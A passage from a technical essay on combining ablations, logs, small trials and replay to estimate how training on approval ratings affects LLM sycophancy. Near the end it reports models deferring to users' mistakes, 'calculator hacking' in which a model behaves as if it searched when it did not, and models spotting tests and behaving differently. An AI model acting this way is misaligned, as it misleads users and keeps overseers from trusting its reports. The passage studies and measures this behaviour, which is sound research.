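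The estimate depends heavily on that independence assumption. Suppose the log draws equally on models with and without ratings, assigned to users at random, but doesn't record which model was used. Of all conversations, 15% end uncorrected: 12% after an acceptance and 3% after a correction. Without the independence assumption, all of these could have come from models with ratings, which would then fail 30% of the time while the others never failed. Or models with ratings could fail 4% of the time and the others 26%. The two sources therefore allow any effect from −22 to +30 points. Only the independence assumption, represented by the missing arrows in the graph, narrows this range to a single estimate of +10 points.

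### When later replies matter

Under the chain, the ratings can affect the outcome only through the first reply. But the same model writes the later replies, so the ratings can also affect the outcome through those. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), several studies that simulated users pushing back after a model's first answer found that models often adopt the users' wrong suggestions and compound the errors over later turns. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the first answer was correct. Its experiments separated the effect of a user's disagreement from that of the wrong answer the user proposed. On short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. How a conversation ends may therefore depend on whether the user repeats the mistake, which Z does not record.

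If training on ratings makes a model more likely to give way under such pressure, X affects Y directly. Suppose that when a model trained with ratings begins by correcting the mistake, 15% of conversations still end uncorrected, compared with 5% for a model trained without them. The true rates are then 24% with ratings and 10% without, a difference of 14 points. If the log comes from a model trained without ratings, the fused formula gives 20% and 10%, a difference of 10 points. If the log comes from a model trained with ratings, it gives 24% and 18%, a difference of 6 points. The formula therefore underestimates the harm with either log.

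A log that covers both kinds of model, and records which is which, solves this problem. Tikka and Karvanen derive the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)),

which keeps x in the first factor and so allows a direct effect. It also allows a hidden cause of X and Z in the log, because the ablations supply the second factor. The same log provides a test of the simpler formula. If conversations with the same kind of first reply end differently depending on the model's training, the chain is wrong.

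### User certainty as a hidden cause

A user who is certain of a mistake may word it so firmly that the model accepts it, and may also resist correction later. Certainty is then a hidden cause of both Z and Y. Suppose half of users are certain. The logged model accepts 80% of their mistakes and 20% of other users' mistakes. The mistake remains uncorrected at the end of the conversation for 40% of certain users and 10% of the others, whatever the first reply was. Changing the first reply would therefore not affect how many conversations end with the mistake uncorrected, and the true rate is 25% with or without ratings.

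In the log, however, 34% of conversations that begin with an acceptance end uncorrected, compared with 16% of those that begin with a correction. Combining these figures with the 60% and 20% from the ablations gives rates of 26.8% and 19.6%, so the formula gives an effect of about 7 points when the true effect is zero.

If both sources recorded certainty, C, the analyst could adjust for it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c Σ_z P(y | z, c) P(z | do(x), c) P(c).

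Holding the prompt fixed is only a partial substitute. It was enough in the earlier graph of a log because the outcome there depended only on the prompt and the reply. Here the outcome also depends on what the user writes next, and two users can send the same message with different degrees of conviction.

Replies can also change how certain users are. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 105 people tried to discover a rule with the help of an ordinary GPT model. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, although the chats made them less likely to find the rule. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people who began with opposite leanings on a question. A sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between them, while an ordinary one narrowed it slightly, though the narrowing was not significant in one of the two analyses. Work cited by Naveed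 and Fain found that sycophantic replies made people more confident of their own position in personal conflicts and more certain in political discussions.

If an acceptance makes a user more certain, that certainty does not bias the fused formula, because it is part of how Z affects Y. Bias arises if models trained with ratings accept mistakes more warmly than other models do, and so leave users more certain. Warmer and cooler acceptances both count as Z=1 but have different consequences, so X affects Y along a path that a yes-or-no record of acceptance misses.

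### Agreement between the sources

The formula applies the log's P(y | z) to models that never appeared in the log. Users must therefore react to a given kind of reply in the same way whichever model wrote it, and Z must mean the same thing in both sources. (Test prompts may also differ from real ones, which is a problem of transportability.)

Even random labelling errors can shrink the estimated effect. Suppose 40% of first replies in the log accept a mistake, and an automated grader mislabels one reply in ten. Conversations labelled as acceptances then include some corrections, and vice versa, so the two groups look more alike than they are. With accurate labels in the ablations, the estimated effect falls from 10 points to about 8. If the same grader also labels the ablations, it falls to about 6. Using one grader for both sources makes the labels consistent but does not remove this bias.

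### Why randomising the reply does not repair hidden confounding

A developer who suspects a hidden cause of Z and Y might run a second experiment. It could send users a first reply that either accepts or corrects a harmless mistake, chosen at random. This gives P(y | do(z)), which no hidden cause can bias. It is then tempting to chain the two experiments:

Σ_z P(y | do(z)) P(z | do(x)).

This can be badly wrong even if the training change affects the outcome only through the first reply. Suppose half of users (U=0) respond well to an immediate correction. The other half (U=1) argue with an immediate correction until the model gives in, but listen later if the model goes along with them at first. The mistake goes uncorrected 90% of the time when the model uses the wrong opening for the user, and 10% of the time when it uses the right one.

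A model trained with ratings has learned to adapt its response to the user. It accepts the mistake at first when U=1 and corrects it when U=0, with a 10% error rate. A model trained without ratings corrects the mistake immediately 90% of the time, regardless of the user.

| | With ratings | Without ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First reply accepts the mistake | 50% | 10% |
| First reply is wrong for the user | 10% | 50% |
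| Conversation ends uncorrected (true rate) | 18% | 50% |
| Conversation ends uncorrected (chained experiments) | 50% | 50% |

With ratings, the true share of conversations that end uncorrected is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. In the experiment on replies, each opening is wrong for half of the users, so 50% of conversations end uncorrected after either one. The average is therefore 50% whatever the distribution of first replies. This estimate misses the 32-point benefit because the ratings help by matching replies to users, and randomising the reply removes that match.

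No formula could recover the effect of the ratings from these two experiments. Suppose the type of user made no difference and every conversation had an even chance of ending uncorrected. The ratings would then have no effect, but both experiments would give exactly the same results. In the terms of general identifiability, Z and Y form one confounded component, and neither experiment shows how they respond jointly to X. An ablation that recorded both would show that joint response, but it would also measure the effect directly.

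Randomising the reply is still a useful check for a hidden cause. In a log from the model with ratings, 18% of conversations end uncorrected after either opening, compared with 50% in the experiment, and this difference shows that a hidden cause is present. Agreement between the log and the experiment is weaker evidence that there is none, because a log from the model without ratings would also show 50% after either opening, even though the hidden cause is present.

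### Long-term outcomes

Researchers meet almost the same problem when a trial ends before the outcome of interest occurs. They look for a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that can stand in for a later one. (A surrogate experiment instead manipulates a stand-in for the treatment.) *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes the *surrogate index*, a widely used method that Susan Athey and colleagues developed. The analyst uses historical data to predict the long-term outcome from short-term outcomes and background traits, then averages the predictions in each arm of the trial. In the running example, the prediction is 30% after an acceptance and 5% after a correction, and averaging within each arm gives the 20% and 10% in the fused formula.

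The method assumes that the trial is properly randomised, and it makes two further assumptions:

- *Surrogacy* means that the treatment is no further help in predicting the long-term outcome once the short-term outcomes and background traits are known.
- *Comparability* means that short-term outcomes predict the long-term outcome equally well, and in the same way, in the historical data and the trial.

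*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies surrogate methods to discounts meant to keep customers. The surrogacy assumption is that a discount affects long-term retention and revenue only through short-term outcomes, such as how much content customers consume and how much they spend.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment has another route to the outcome or if a hidden cause affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). Measuring more short-term outcomes makes another route less likely, but it does not remove the hidden cause. The analyst may then overestimate the long-term effect or even encounter the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. In simulations in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), estimates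 were better when analysts used a fuller set of short-term measurements. This is a reason for the developer to record the tone of the first reply and the model's response to an objection, as well as whether the model accepted the mistake.

#### When the observational data include the treatment

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation*, consider a richer observational source that records the treatment and both the short-term and long-term outcomes, but has hidden confounding. Their example is again class size and test scores. New York school records include eighth-grade scores, while the randomised trial, Project STAR, followed pupils only through third grade. A release history that records X, Z and Y would be the same kind of source.

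All of the methods discussed assume that the trial is internally valid and that its results apply to the observational population. These assumptions are not enough to identify the effect, so each method adds another.

| Added assumption | What it would mean for the developer |
|---|---|
| Latent unconfoundedness | Among releases whose first replies would be the same under a given choice about ratings, that choice is unrelated to how conversations would end |
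| Equal confounding bias | Hidden differences between teams distort the comparison of first replies and the comparison of endings by the same number of points |
| A shared association | Some recorded confounder, such as budget, has the same additive association with first replies as with endings |
| A proxy for the hidden cause | The records contain a variable, such as a staff survey about priorities, that reflects the hidden cause but is otherwise unrelated to the outcomes |

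Athey and colleagues introduced the assumption of latent unconfoundedness, which leads to a formula like Tikka and Karvanen's, with the treatment kept in the observational factor. Ghassami and colleagues think this assumption is often too strong. Except in special cases, it implies that no hidden cause of the treatment also directly affects the long-term outcome. In one such case, the short-term outcome reveals the hidden cause exactly, with no noise of its own, which seems unlikely for a model's first replies.

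Equal confounding bias resembles the "parallel trends" assumption that economists use when they compare changes in two groups over time. Suppose the ablations show that ratings raise first-reply acceptance by 40 points, but the release history shows a rise of only 30 because careful teams use ratings more often. Confounding has therefore lowered the release-history estimate by 10 points. The method assumes that confounding lowers the estimated effect on endings by the same amount, and adds 10 points to that estimate.

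That can overcorrect. In the running example, an extra 10 points of acceptance adds only 2.5 points of uncorrected endings, because the rates of uncorrected endings after acceptance and after correction differ by 25 points. If carefulness affects endings only through the first reply, the effect estimated from the release history is 7.5 points. Adding the full 10 points gives 17.5, but the true effect is 10. Ghassami and colleagues find their alternative assumptions more plausible in practice than latent unconfoundedness, but stress that none is logically weaker than it. The developer has to choose the assumption that fits its own teams and records.

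#### Learning from past experiments

Companies can also estimate a surrogate index from experiments they have already run. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, distinguishes this from estimating one with observational data. The simplest version, an "autosurrogate", uses the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric.

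*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses the average results of many experiments to relate long-term outcomes to short-term ones. This relaxes both surrogacy and comparability. The relationship must hold for the averages, but individual users' deviations from it may be distributed differently across arms or experiments. The method needs at least as many experiments as short-term measurements, and usually far more. A company that constantly tests small changes to its product may have enough, but a developer with six ablations doesn't and must rely on observational data and the stronger assumptions.

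### Searching for a formula

An analyst can find the fused formula by hand when there are three variables, but with ten variables and several incomplete sources it is hard to know which rule to try next. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources*, introduced *do-search*, an algorithm that tries the rules systematically. Its inputs are the target effect, the causal graph and a list of available distributions, each of which may cover only some of the variables. The algorithm applies every permitted rule to the distributions on the list, adds any new ones it derives, and repeats until it derives the effect or can derive nothing new.

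In the running example, the list starts with P(z | do(x)) from the ablations and P(z, y) from the log. One successful path follows.

1. Conditioning P(z, y) on z gives P(y | z).
2. Rule 3 turns this into P(y | do(x), z).
3. Multiplying by P(z | do(x)) gives P(y, z | do(x)).
4. Summing over z gives P(y | do(x)).

The algorithm then traces these steps backwards to write the formula in terms of the original sources. Tabell and colleagues give the example of the chain X → Z → Y, with a separate table for each pair of neighbouring variables. They say no existing identification algorithm can handle this case without searching through the rules in this way.

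Tikka and colleagues also give a less obvious example, about the effect of an employee's performance on salary. A company's registry records salary (Y), bonus (B), education (E) and performance (X). An anonymous survey records attitude (A), bonus and performance, and nobody can link its answers to the registry. Do-search returns

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{b,a} P(a) P(b | x, a) Σ_e P(e) P(y | x, b, e).

The survey gives the effect of performance on bonuses, adjusted for attitude. The registry gives the effect on salary at each level of bonus, adjusted for education. Calculating the effect does not require the joint distribution of all five variables, which the algorithm could not derive. A developer may be in a similar position if its privacy rules prevent it from linking two sets of records.

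#### The cost of searching

The number of possible distributions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each variable can be measured, set by intervention, held fixed by conditioning or absent, and at least one must be measured. With d variables this allows 4^d − 3^d distributions, which is 37 for three variables, about 990,000 for ten and about 16 million for twelve. In the worst case, a search derives nearly all of them without reaching the effect.

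Tikka and colleagues reduce the work in several ways. They leave out Rule 1, because Rules 2 and 3 together can reproduce its results, and they expand the distributions most similar to the target first. They also reject some problems immediately, for example when no source measures the outcome.

In tests on 1,071 random graphs with ten variables, these improvements cut the program's average search time from 75.2 to 32.7 seconds when a formula existed, and from 139.7 to 105.2 seconds when the search failed. Failed searches gain less because the algorithm has to try all the steps, so their order does not matter.

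### Pruning and clustering

Removing even a few variables saves a lot of time, but a careless simplification can change the answer. Tabell and colleagues worked out when an analyst can safely simplify a graph with several sources. *Pruning* removes variables that make no difference to whether the effect is identified. Their theorems cover three kinds:

- variables that do not affect the outcome, directly or indirectly;
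- variables that are independent of the outcome once the treatment is set, subject to some conditions on how they connect to the treatment;
- groups of variables that connect to the rest of the graph through a single variable.

In each case, a variable can be removed only if no source sets it or conditions on it. A thumbs-up clicked at the end of a conversation does not affect how the conversation ended, so the developer can normally prune it. But if the log contains only rated conversations, it conditions on the decision to rate, and pruning that decision would hide the selection bias.

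*Clustering* replaces several variables with one. Tabell and colleagues use *transit clusters*, groups that transmit influence as a single variable would. All members with causes outside the group must share the same outside causes, and all members with effects outside it must share the same outside effects. The members must also be suitably connected within the group. For example, training may affect a model's reasoning, which affects the content and tone of its reply, and these both affect the user. Reasoning, content and tone could then form a cluster called "reply". Any source that covers part of this cluster must include both content and tone, because they are the members that affect the user.

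If the effect is identifiable in the clustered graph, it is also identifiable in the original, but the reverse is not always true. In a graph from a study of artery disease, Tabell and colleagues treated several metabolic variables as one cluster, and the effect of health-related behaviour on artery thickness was not identifiable. When they split the cluster into two variables with a particular structure, the same sources were enough to identify the effect. They therefore provide an algorithm that checks whether an effect that is not identifiable in the clustered graph is also not identifiable in the original.

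Pruning and merging variables can greatly reduce the maximum number of distributions in real graphs. One published graph of tobacco prices and infant mortality has 17 variables. For the effect of prices on second-hand smoking during pregnancy, Tabell and colleagues pruned nine variables and merged education with the mother's age, leaving seven. This reduced the maximum from about 17 billion distributions to about 14,000.

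They also ran 108,933 random problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Without simplification, 6.6% exceeded the limit. The table gives the median time saved, with negative numbers for time lost.

| Variables in the original graph | Effect identified in the simplified graph | Effect not identified, and the check succeeded | No simplification was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.03 seconds | 0 seconds | −0.12 seconds |
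| 10 | 9.5 seconds | 21.7 seconds | −0.5 seconds |
| 12 | 278 seconds | 726 seconds | −4.3 seconds |

The check succeeded in 52% of the cases that needed it. Every random graph contained at least one variable to prune and one cluster, so the results do not show how often real graphs can be simplified. But when no simplification was usable, the median time spent trying was under five seconds at every graph size, and the benefit of a usable one grows quickly with the size of the graph. Simplification can also save money on data collection, because the developer does not need to measure variables that can be pruned.

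### Identified quantities that the rules miss

A successful search proves that an effect is identified, but a failed search rules out identification only where do-calculus is complete. Karvanen and colleagues noted in 2020 that its completeness was still an open question for sources that cover different variables. In November 2026, Kivva and colleagues showed that it is not complete in that setting.

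The counterexample has the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, in which only U is hidden. For illustration, U could be a team's budget, which affects both whether the reward model scores agreement higher (X) and whether the training includes safety data (Z). The reward model affects whether the released model accepts users' mistakes (W), and the safety data affects whether it refuses dangerous requests (T). The company has three separate tables, one recording X and Z, one X and T, and one Z and W. It wants to know P(W=1, T=1), the probability that a model both accepts mistakes and refuses dangerous requests.

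Code each variable as 1 or −1, with both values equally common. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between X and Z, 0.08 between X and T, and 0.10 between Z and W. Correlations between two-valued variables multiply along a path like this one. The 0.10 between Z and W is therefore the 0.2 between Z and X multiplied by the correlation between X and W, which must be 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the 0.08 between X and T gives a correlation of 0.04 between W and T. In a single step,

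0.08 × 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.04,

and P(W=1, T=1) = (1 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.26.

If X and Z are uncorrelated, the other two correlations are also zero, and the division fails because the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0. The tables then no longer determine how strongly X affects W, but they still determine the probability. W and T are connected only through the link between X and Z, so they must be independent, and the probability is 0.25. The quantity is therefore identified in every case, but the calculation depends on whether X and Z are correlated.

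Do-calculus cannot switch between calculations in this way. A derivation depends on the graph and on which tables are available, not on the numbers in them, so it must produce one formula that works for all numbers. For two-valued variables, each step only adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, so the result is always a ratio of two polynomials in the tables' entries. Kivva and colleagues proved that if such a ratio equals the product of the two correlations divided by the third wherever that quotient is defined, its denominator must be zero when all three correlations are zero.

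For variables with more than two values, the division becomes a system of linear equations for P(w | x). The system may have many solutions, and the tables may not determine which is correct. Kivva and colleagues proved that every solution gives the same P(w, t). The analyst can therefore use any of them, although choosing an arbitrary solution is not one of the rules of probability or do-calculus.

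The quantity in this counterexample, P(w, t), is observational. It contains no do(), and the difficulty is in combining ordinary probabilities from overlapping tables. The theorem therefore does not show how often the rules miss the effect of a treatment such as the approval ratings, but it does show that a failed search does not prove the sources inadequate. Do-search would fail here, where the tables determine the answer, and also in the example of the two types of user, where the experiments do not determine it. To prove that the effect is not identified, a developer whose search fails needs a pair of worlds with identical data and different effects, like the pair in that example.

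## Replaying models on logged prompts with a small randomised trial

The fused formula takes users' reactions from a log, where users' hidden traits can distort them. A developer that can run even a small experiment on users can take the reactions from that experiment instead. Jin and Syrgkanis analyse a design with three sources: a large log in which users chose their own models, a small trial that assigns models at random, and *replay*, which means running a model on stored prompts to see what it would have replied. They prove that the trial and replay together are enough to determine how well each model performs, and that the logs only make the estimates more precise.

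### The graph, the assumptions and the proof

The variables in their graph, lettered as in the earlier graph of a log, are the context Q (the prompt and anything else the model receives), the hidden user state U, the model V, the reply M and the outcome Y, which is a score between 0 and 1. As before, U confounds V and Y. The proof depends on there being no arrow from U to M and no arrow from V to Y. Because V has no arrow to Y, a model can affect the outcome only through its reply. The aim is to find each model's *value*, the average outcome if every conversation used that model.

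Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions.

- **A1, randomisation.** In the trial, the choice of model is unrelated to the user's hidden state.
- **A2, valid replay.** Replayed replies have the same distribution as the replies the model would give in use, and they include none that the model could not have given in the trial.
- **A3, stable outcomes.** The log and the trial measure the same outcome, and a given reply to a given user in a given context has the same consequences in the log, in the trial and after release.
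- **A4, stateless replies.** Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no influence on the reply. This limits the design to single-round exchanges.
- **A5, matching contexts.** The contexts in the trial come from the population that the developer cares about.

Let r(q, m) be the average outcome in the trial when the context is q and the reply is m. The proof has four steps.

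1. By A1 and A4, neither the model nor the reply depends on the user's hidden state once the context is fixed. Users who receive different replies to the same prompt are therefore alike on average, and r(q, m) measures what the reply does.
2. By A3, the same r(q, m) would apply if the developer gave everyone model v.
3. By A2, replay supplies the probability of each reply, so E[Y | do(v), q] = Σ_m r(q, m) P(m | q, do(v)).
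4. By A5, averaging this over the trial's contexts gives the model's overall value.

None of these steps uses the log. To see what would go wrong if r(q, m) came from the log, suppose many users send the same prompt containing the same mistake, and the outcome is whether they still believe it the next day. Half the users are certain they are right. If the model accepts the mistake, 60% of the certain users and 40% of the others still believe it. If the model corrects the mistake, 30% of the certain users and 10% of the others still believe it. A model trained with approval ratings accepts the mistake 60% of the time, and a model trained without them accepts it 20% of the time. In the log, 80% of the certain users and 20% of the others choose the model trained with ratings.

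| Method | With ratings | Without ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison in the log | 44% | 20% | 24 points |
| Replay, with replies scored from the log | 39% | 25% | 14 points |
| Replay, with replies scored from the trial | 38% | 26% | 12 points |

The last row is correct. In the trial, each kind of reply reaches the same mix of users, so 50% still believe the mistake after an acceptance and 20% after a correction. In the log, some users get acceptances more often than others, so the figures become 53% and 18%.

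If the model infers the type of user from the prompt and adapts its replies to that type, averaging within each prompt also preserves that match. The design therefore avoids the error that came from chaining two experiments.

Random assignment makes the average outcome in a model's trial arm an unbiased estimate of that model's value, even without replay, although Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both the trial and replay. Replay lets the developer get more out of the same trial, because conversations from every arm help to estimate r(q, m), which the developer can then apply to thousands of replayed replies.

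### Scoring a checkpoint outside the trial

The theorem covers only models in the trial, but its proof supports a wider use. Since the model affects the outcome only through its reply, r(q, m) does not depend on which model wrote m. Let w be a checkpoint that no trial user ever saw. If A2, A3 and A4 also hold for w, then

E[Y | do(w), q] = Σ_m r(q, m) P(m | q, do(w)),

provided that every reply w might give to a prompt is one that at least one model in the trial might give to the same prompt. For a model in the trial, this support condition holds automatically if replay is accurate. For a new checkpoint it is a real restriction.

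The condition, taken literally, is easy to meet because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives almost any text some tiny probability. Meeting it helps little, though, because a trial will hardly ever contain the same long reply twice. The developer has to estimate r(q, m) from features of the text, so the new checkpoint's replies must have features that the trial covered.

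In the example above, suppose that a third checkpoint, trained with a heavier weight on ratings, accepts the mistake 75% of the time in replay. The predicted share of users who still believe the mistake is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%. But suppose this checkpoint also praises the user's knowledge whenever it accepts a mistake, which neither trial model did, and 70% of praised users still believe the mistake. The true share is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%. The trial has no data on new kinds of reply like this one, although a developer would most like to know about training changes that produce them.

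### What the logs can add

Logs might reduce the error of an estimate based on a few dozen trial outcomes, even when they aren't needed for identification. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of estimating the scoring rule r(q, m).

| Method | Use of the logs | Use of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | None | Fits the scoring rule |
| Logs only | Fit the scoring rule | None |
| Representation | Extra labels, such as ratings, give a compact description of each prompt and reply | Fits the scoring rule to that description |
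| Grounded correction | Provide a first version of the scoring rule | Fits a correction to it |
| Cross-validated pooling | Enter the fit with some weight | Enters the fit and determines the weight |
| Residual pooling | Provide a first version and help to fit a correction | Helps to fit the correction and determines the weight |

The grounded correction comes from *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018). The method estimates an effect from confounded data, compares it with a trial's estimate where the two overlap, and fits a simple function to the difference. Suppose that, in the log, switching models appears to raise uncorrected mistakes by 10 points on short prompts, 14 on medium ones and 18 on long ones. A trial that covers only short and medium prompts finds increases of 6 and 8 points, so the corrections are −4 and −6. If the correction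 changes by the same amount with each step in length, it is −8 for long prompts, and the effect there is 10 points.

Here the logs do help to identify the effect, because the trial has no long prompts. This requires an assumption about the shape of the confounding, which the data cannot confirm for long prompts. Kallus and colleagues point out that this assumption is still weaker than the usual one of no hidden confounding, which amounts to setting the correction to zero everywhere.

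Cross-validated pooling comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. In the simplest case the estimate is

(1 − λ) × trial average + λ × log average.

To choose λ, the analyst holds out one part of the trial, computes the combined estimate from the rest and the logs, and compares it with the held-out part. The analyst repeats this for each part and picks the λ with the smallest average squared error. Badly biased logs pull the combined estimate away from the trial data, so they tend to receive little weight.

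Yang and colleagues proved that the expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the trial, however biased the logs are. They also proved, for the simplest case, that no method with this guarantee can make the error shrink faster, even if the logs are unbiased. More log data can therefore reduce the error by some factor but cannot replace a larger trial.

The gain from pooling the logs with the trial depends on the size of the logs' bias relative to the trial's standard error. In simulations, pooling reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 35% when the bias was about 0.8 standard errors, made no difference at about 1.2, and multiplied the error by 1.2 to 1.8 at about 2. For a trial with a standard error of 3 points, pooling reduces the error if the logs are off by 2.4 points and increases it if they are off by 6.

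A well-known study of job training shows that cross-validation can give a biased comparison almost no weight in one analysis and a large weight in another. The trial estimated that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794, while comparing the trainees with people in a national survey gave a loss of $15,205. When cross-validation was used to combine the two estimates, the survey got almost no weight and the result was $1,761. After adjustment for age, schooling, past earnings and other traits, the trial gave a gain of $1,671 and the survey comparison $4. The survey then got an average weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate fell to $1,282. In simulated data modelled on this case, the typical error was $734 with pooling and $647 with the trial alone.

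Older methods have similar trouble with small trials. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024) reviews "test-then-pool" methods, which merge the trial and observational data unless they differ significantly. When the trial is small, the test rarely detects a difference, so the analyst often merges biased data. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2024), by the same researchers, instead raises the likelihood of the observational data to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by how well the resulting model predicts.

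### The summarisation and coding benchmarks

Jin and Syrgkanis tested the six methods on summaries of 48 difficult news articles. Twenty systems, most of them built from two small open models, each wrote one summary per article. A language model scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and these qualities were weighted differently for four imaginary types of user. Each method then recommended a system for held-out articles. *Regret* is how far the recommended system's score fell below the best system's, on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

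| Method | 2,000 log rows, 20 trial labels | 2,000 log rows, 200 trial labels | 20,000 log rows, 20 trial labels | 20,000 log rows, 200 trial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Representation | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |
| Grounded correction | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Cross-validated pooling | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

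With 20 trial labels, the best method that used logs had lower regret than the trial alone, by 0.0042 with the smaller log and 0.0020 with the larger one. With 200 labels, the trial alone was slightly better than every method that used logs. These differences are small compared with the noise, even after averaging over 30 repetitions. The trial-only method doesn't use the logs, yet its regret fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 with the larger log. This drop, probably due to resampling, is about as large as the advantage of using logs.

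Across all 48 combinations of settings, cross-validated pooling had the best average rank, with regret 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting. The figure was 8.8% for the trial-only method and 24% for residual pooling. It was only 7.9% for the logs-only method, so the confounding built into this benchmark did little harm, and the benchmark is a weak test of methods for removing confounding. The ranking depended on the outcome. When only near-perfect summaries earned a high score, the trial-only method had lower average regret than cross-validated pooling (0.0376 versus 0.0423).

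The pattern was clearer in a simulated version with known true values. With 20,000 log rows and 20 trial labels, cross-validated pooling performed best at all six levels of confounding, but with 100 trial labels, the trial-only method performed best at five of the six.

The doubly robust correction described earlier for routers was also used to estimate each summarisation system's average value. With 20,000 log rows, it reduced the logs-only method's typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 but nearly doubled the trial-only method's error, from 0.084 to 0.161. With 20 systems assigned at random, the formula multiplies each prediction error in the trial by 20, so a small trial adds a lot of noise.

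The coding benchmark used real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and one stored patch for each pair of issue and coding agent. The outcome combined whether the patch fixed the problem with its size, locality and focus on the issue. With 2,000 log rows and 100 trial labels, the representation method did best when the outcome gave little weight to fixing the problem. Its regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the best log-based method at a weight of zero, about equal at 0.25, and 0.0415 higher at full weight. The method built its compact description from patch statistics, which predict tidiness much better than they predict success. A developer who compresses replies into a few features could likewise lose information that matters, such as whether a polite reply contains a correction.

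Jin and Syrgkanis built the logs and the trials in both benchmarks by resampling a fixed pool of replies under rules they had set, so no real users chose models. The results can be used to compare ways of estimating r(q, m), but not to test whether A1 to A5 hold in real use. Jin and Syrgkanis still recommend a live randomised trial before any decision about deployment.

### Why the logs mattered in the fused formula

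Like the fused formula, this formula averages the consequences of replies over the replies that a model gives. The ablations behind the fused formula did not reach users and recorded only first replies to test prompts, so only the log showed what happened afterwards. Here the trial reaches users and records the model, the reply and the outcome of the same conversation. The consequences can therefore be estimated from the trial without confounding, and the log is not needed for identification.

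The proof also implies that a log can sometimes replace the trial. If everyone in the log used the same model, nobody chose between models, so A1 holds trivially. Under A3 and A4, the log then gives an unbiased estimate of r(q, m) for any reply that model might have given. A developer with one released model could therefore retrain it without the ratings, replay the new version, and use the old log to score its replies.

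In practice, identical prompts are again rare, and users' certainty can bias comparisons within a broader category of prompts. A trial with two models has the same problem if the analyst estimates r(q, m) from coarse categories, since A4 holds only when the whole context is fixed. But the trial also provides a check, because the plain average in each arm does not depend on the categories.

### When replay alone is enough

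Replay can't show what a version trained without the ratings would have said unless the developer has trained one. If both versions exist, the data needed depend on the outcome. A grader can tell from the prompt and reply alone whether the reply leaves a mistake uncorrected. For that outcome, the developer can run both models on logged prompts and compare the results, without a trial on users or logged outcomes. With 100,000 prompts containing mistakes, a difference between 11% and 17% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

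Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this kind of replay at OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving users about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. OpenAI has since made the method part of its pre-release safety review.

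Replay was good at predicting large changes. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right in 7. Replay was much less useful for small changes. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same gave a better forecast than replay in 9 of the 20 categories, and replay was no better than that assumption on average.

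The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own prompts, so any remaining difference from its behaviour in real use had to come from the replay environment and not from a change in what users asked. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

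The comparison tests A2 directly, and any developer can run it on a released model. If replay distorts the rates of both versions by the same factor, their ratio is still correct but the difference in percentage points is not. Replaying the same model on older and newer prompts also shows how much A5 matters. In this study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

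A2 would also fail if models recognised replay as a test and behaved differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Researchers outside the company can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, but predictions from it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data.

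The developer needs fusion when it cannot afford to train the full-scale model, or when the outcome depends on what users do. Replay cannot show whether a user believed a correction, acted on bad advice or came back the next day. For those outcomes, the developer needs either the trial or a log and the stronger assumptions of the fused formula.

### Memory, long conversations and agents

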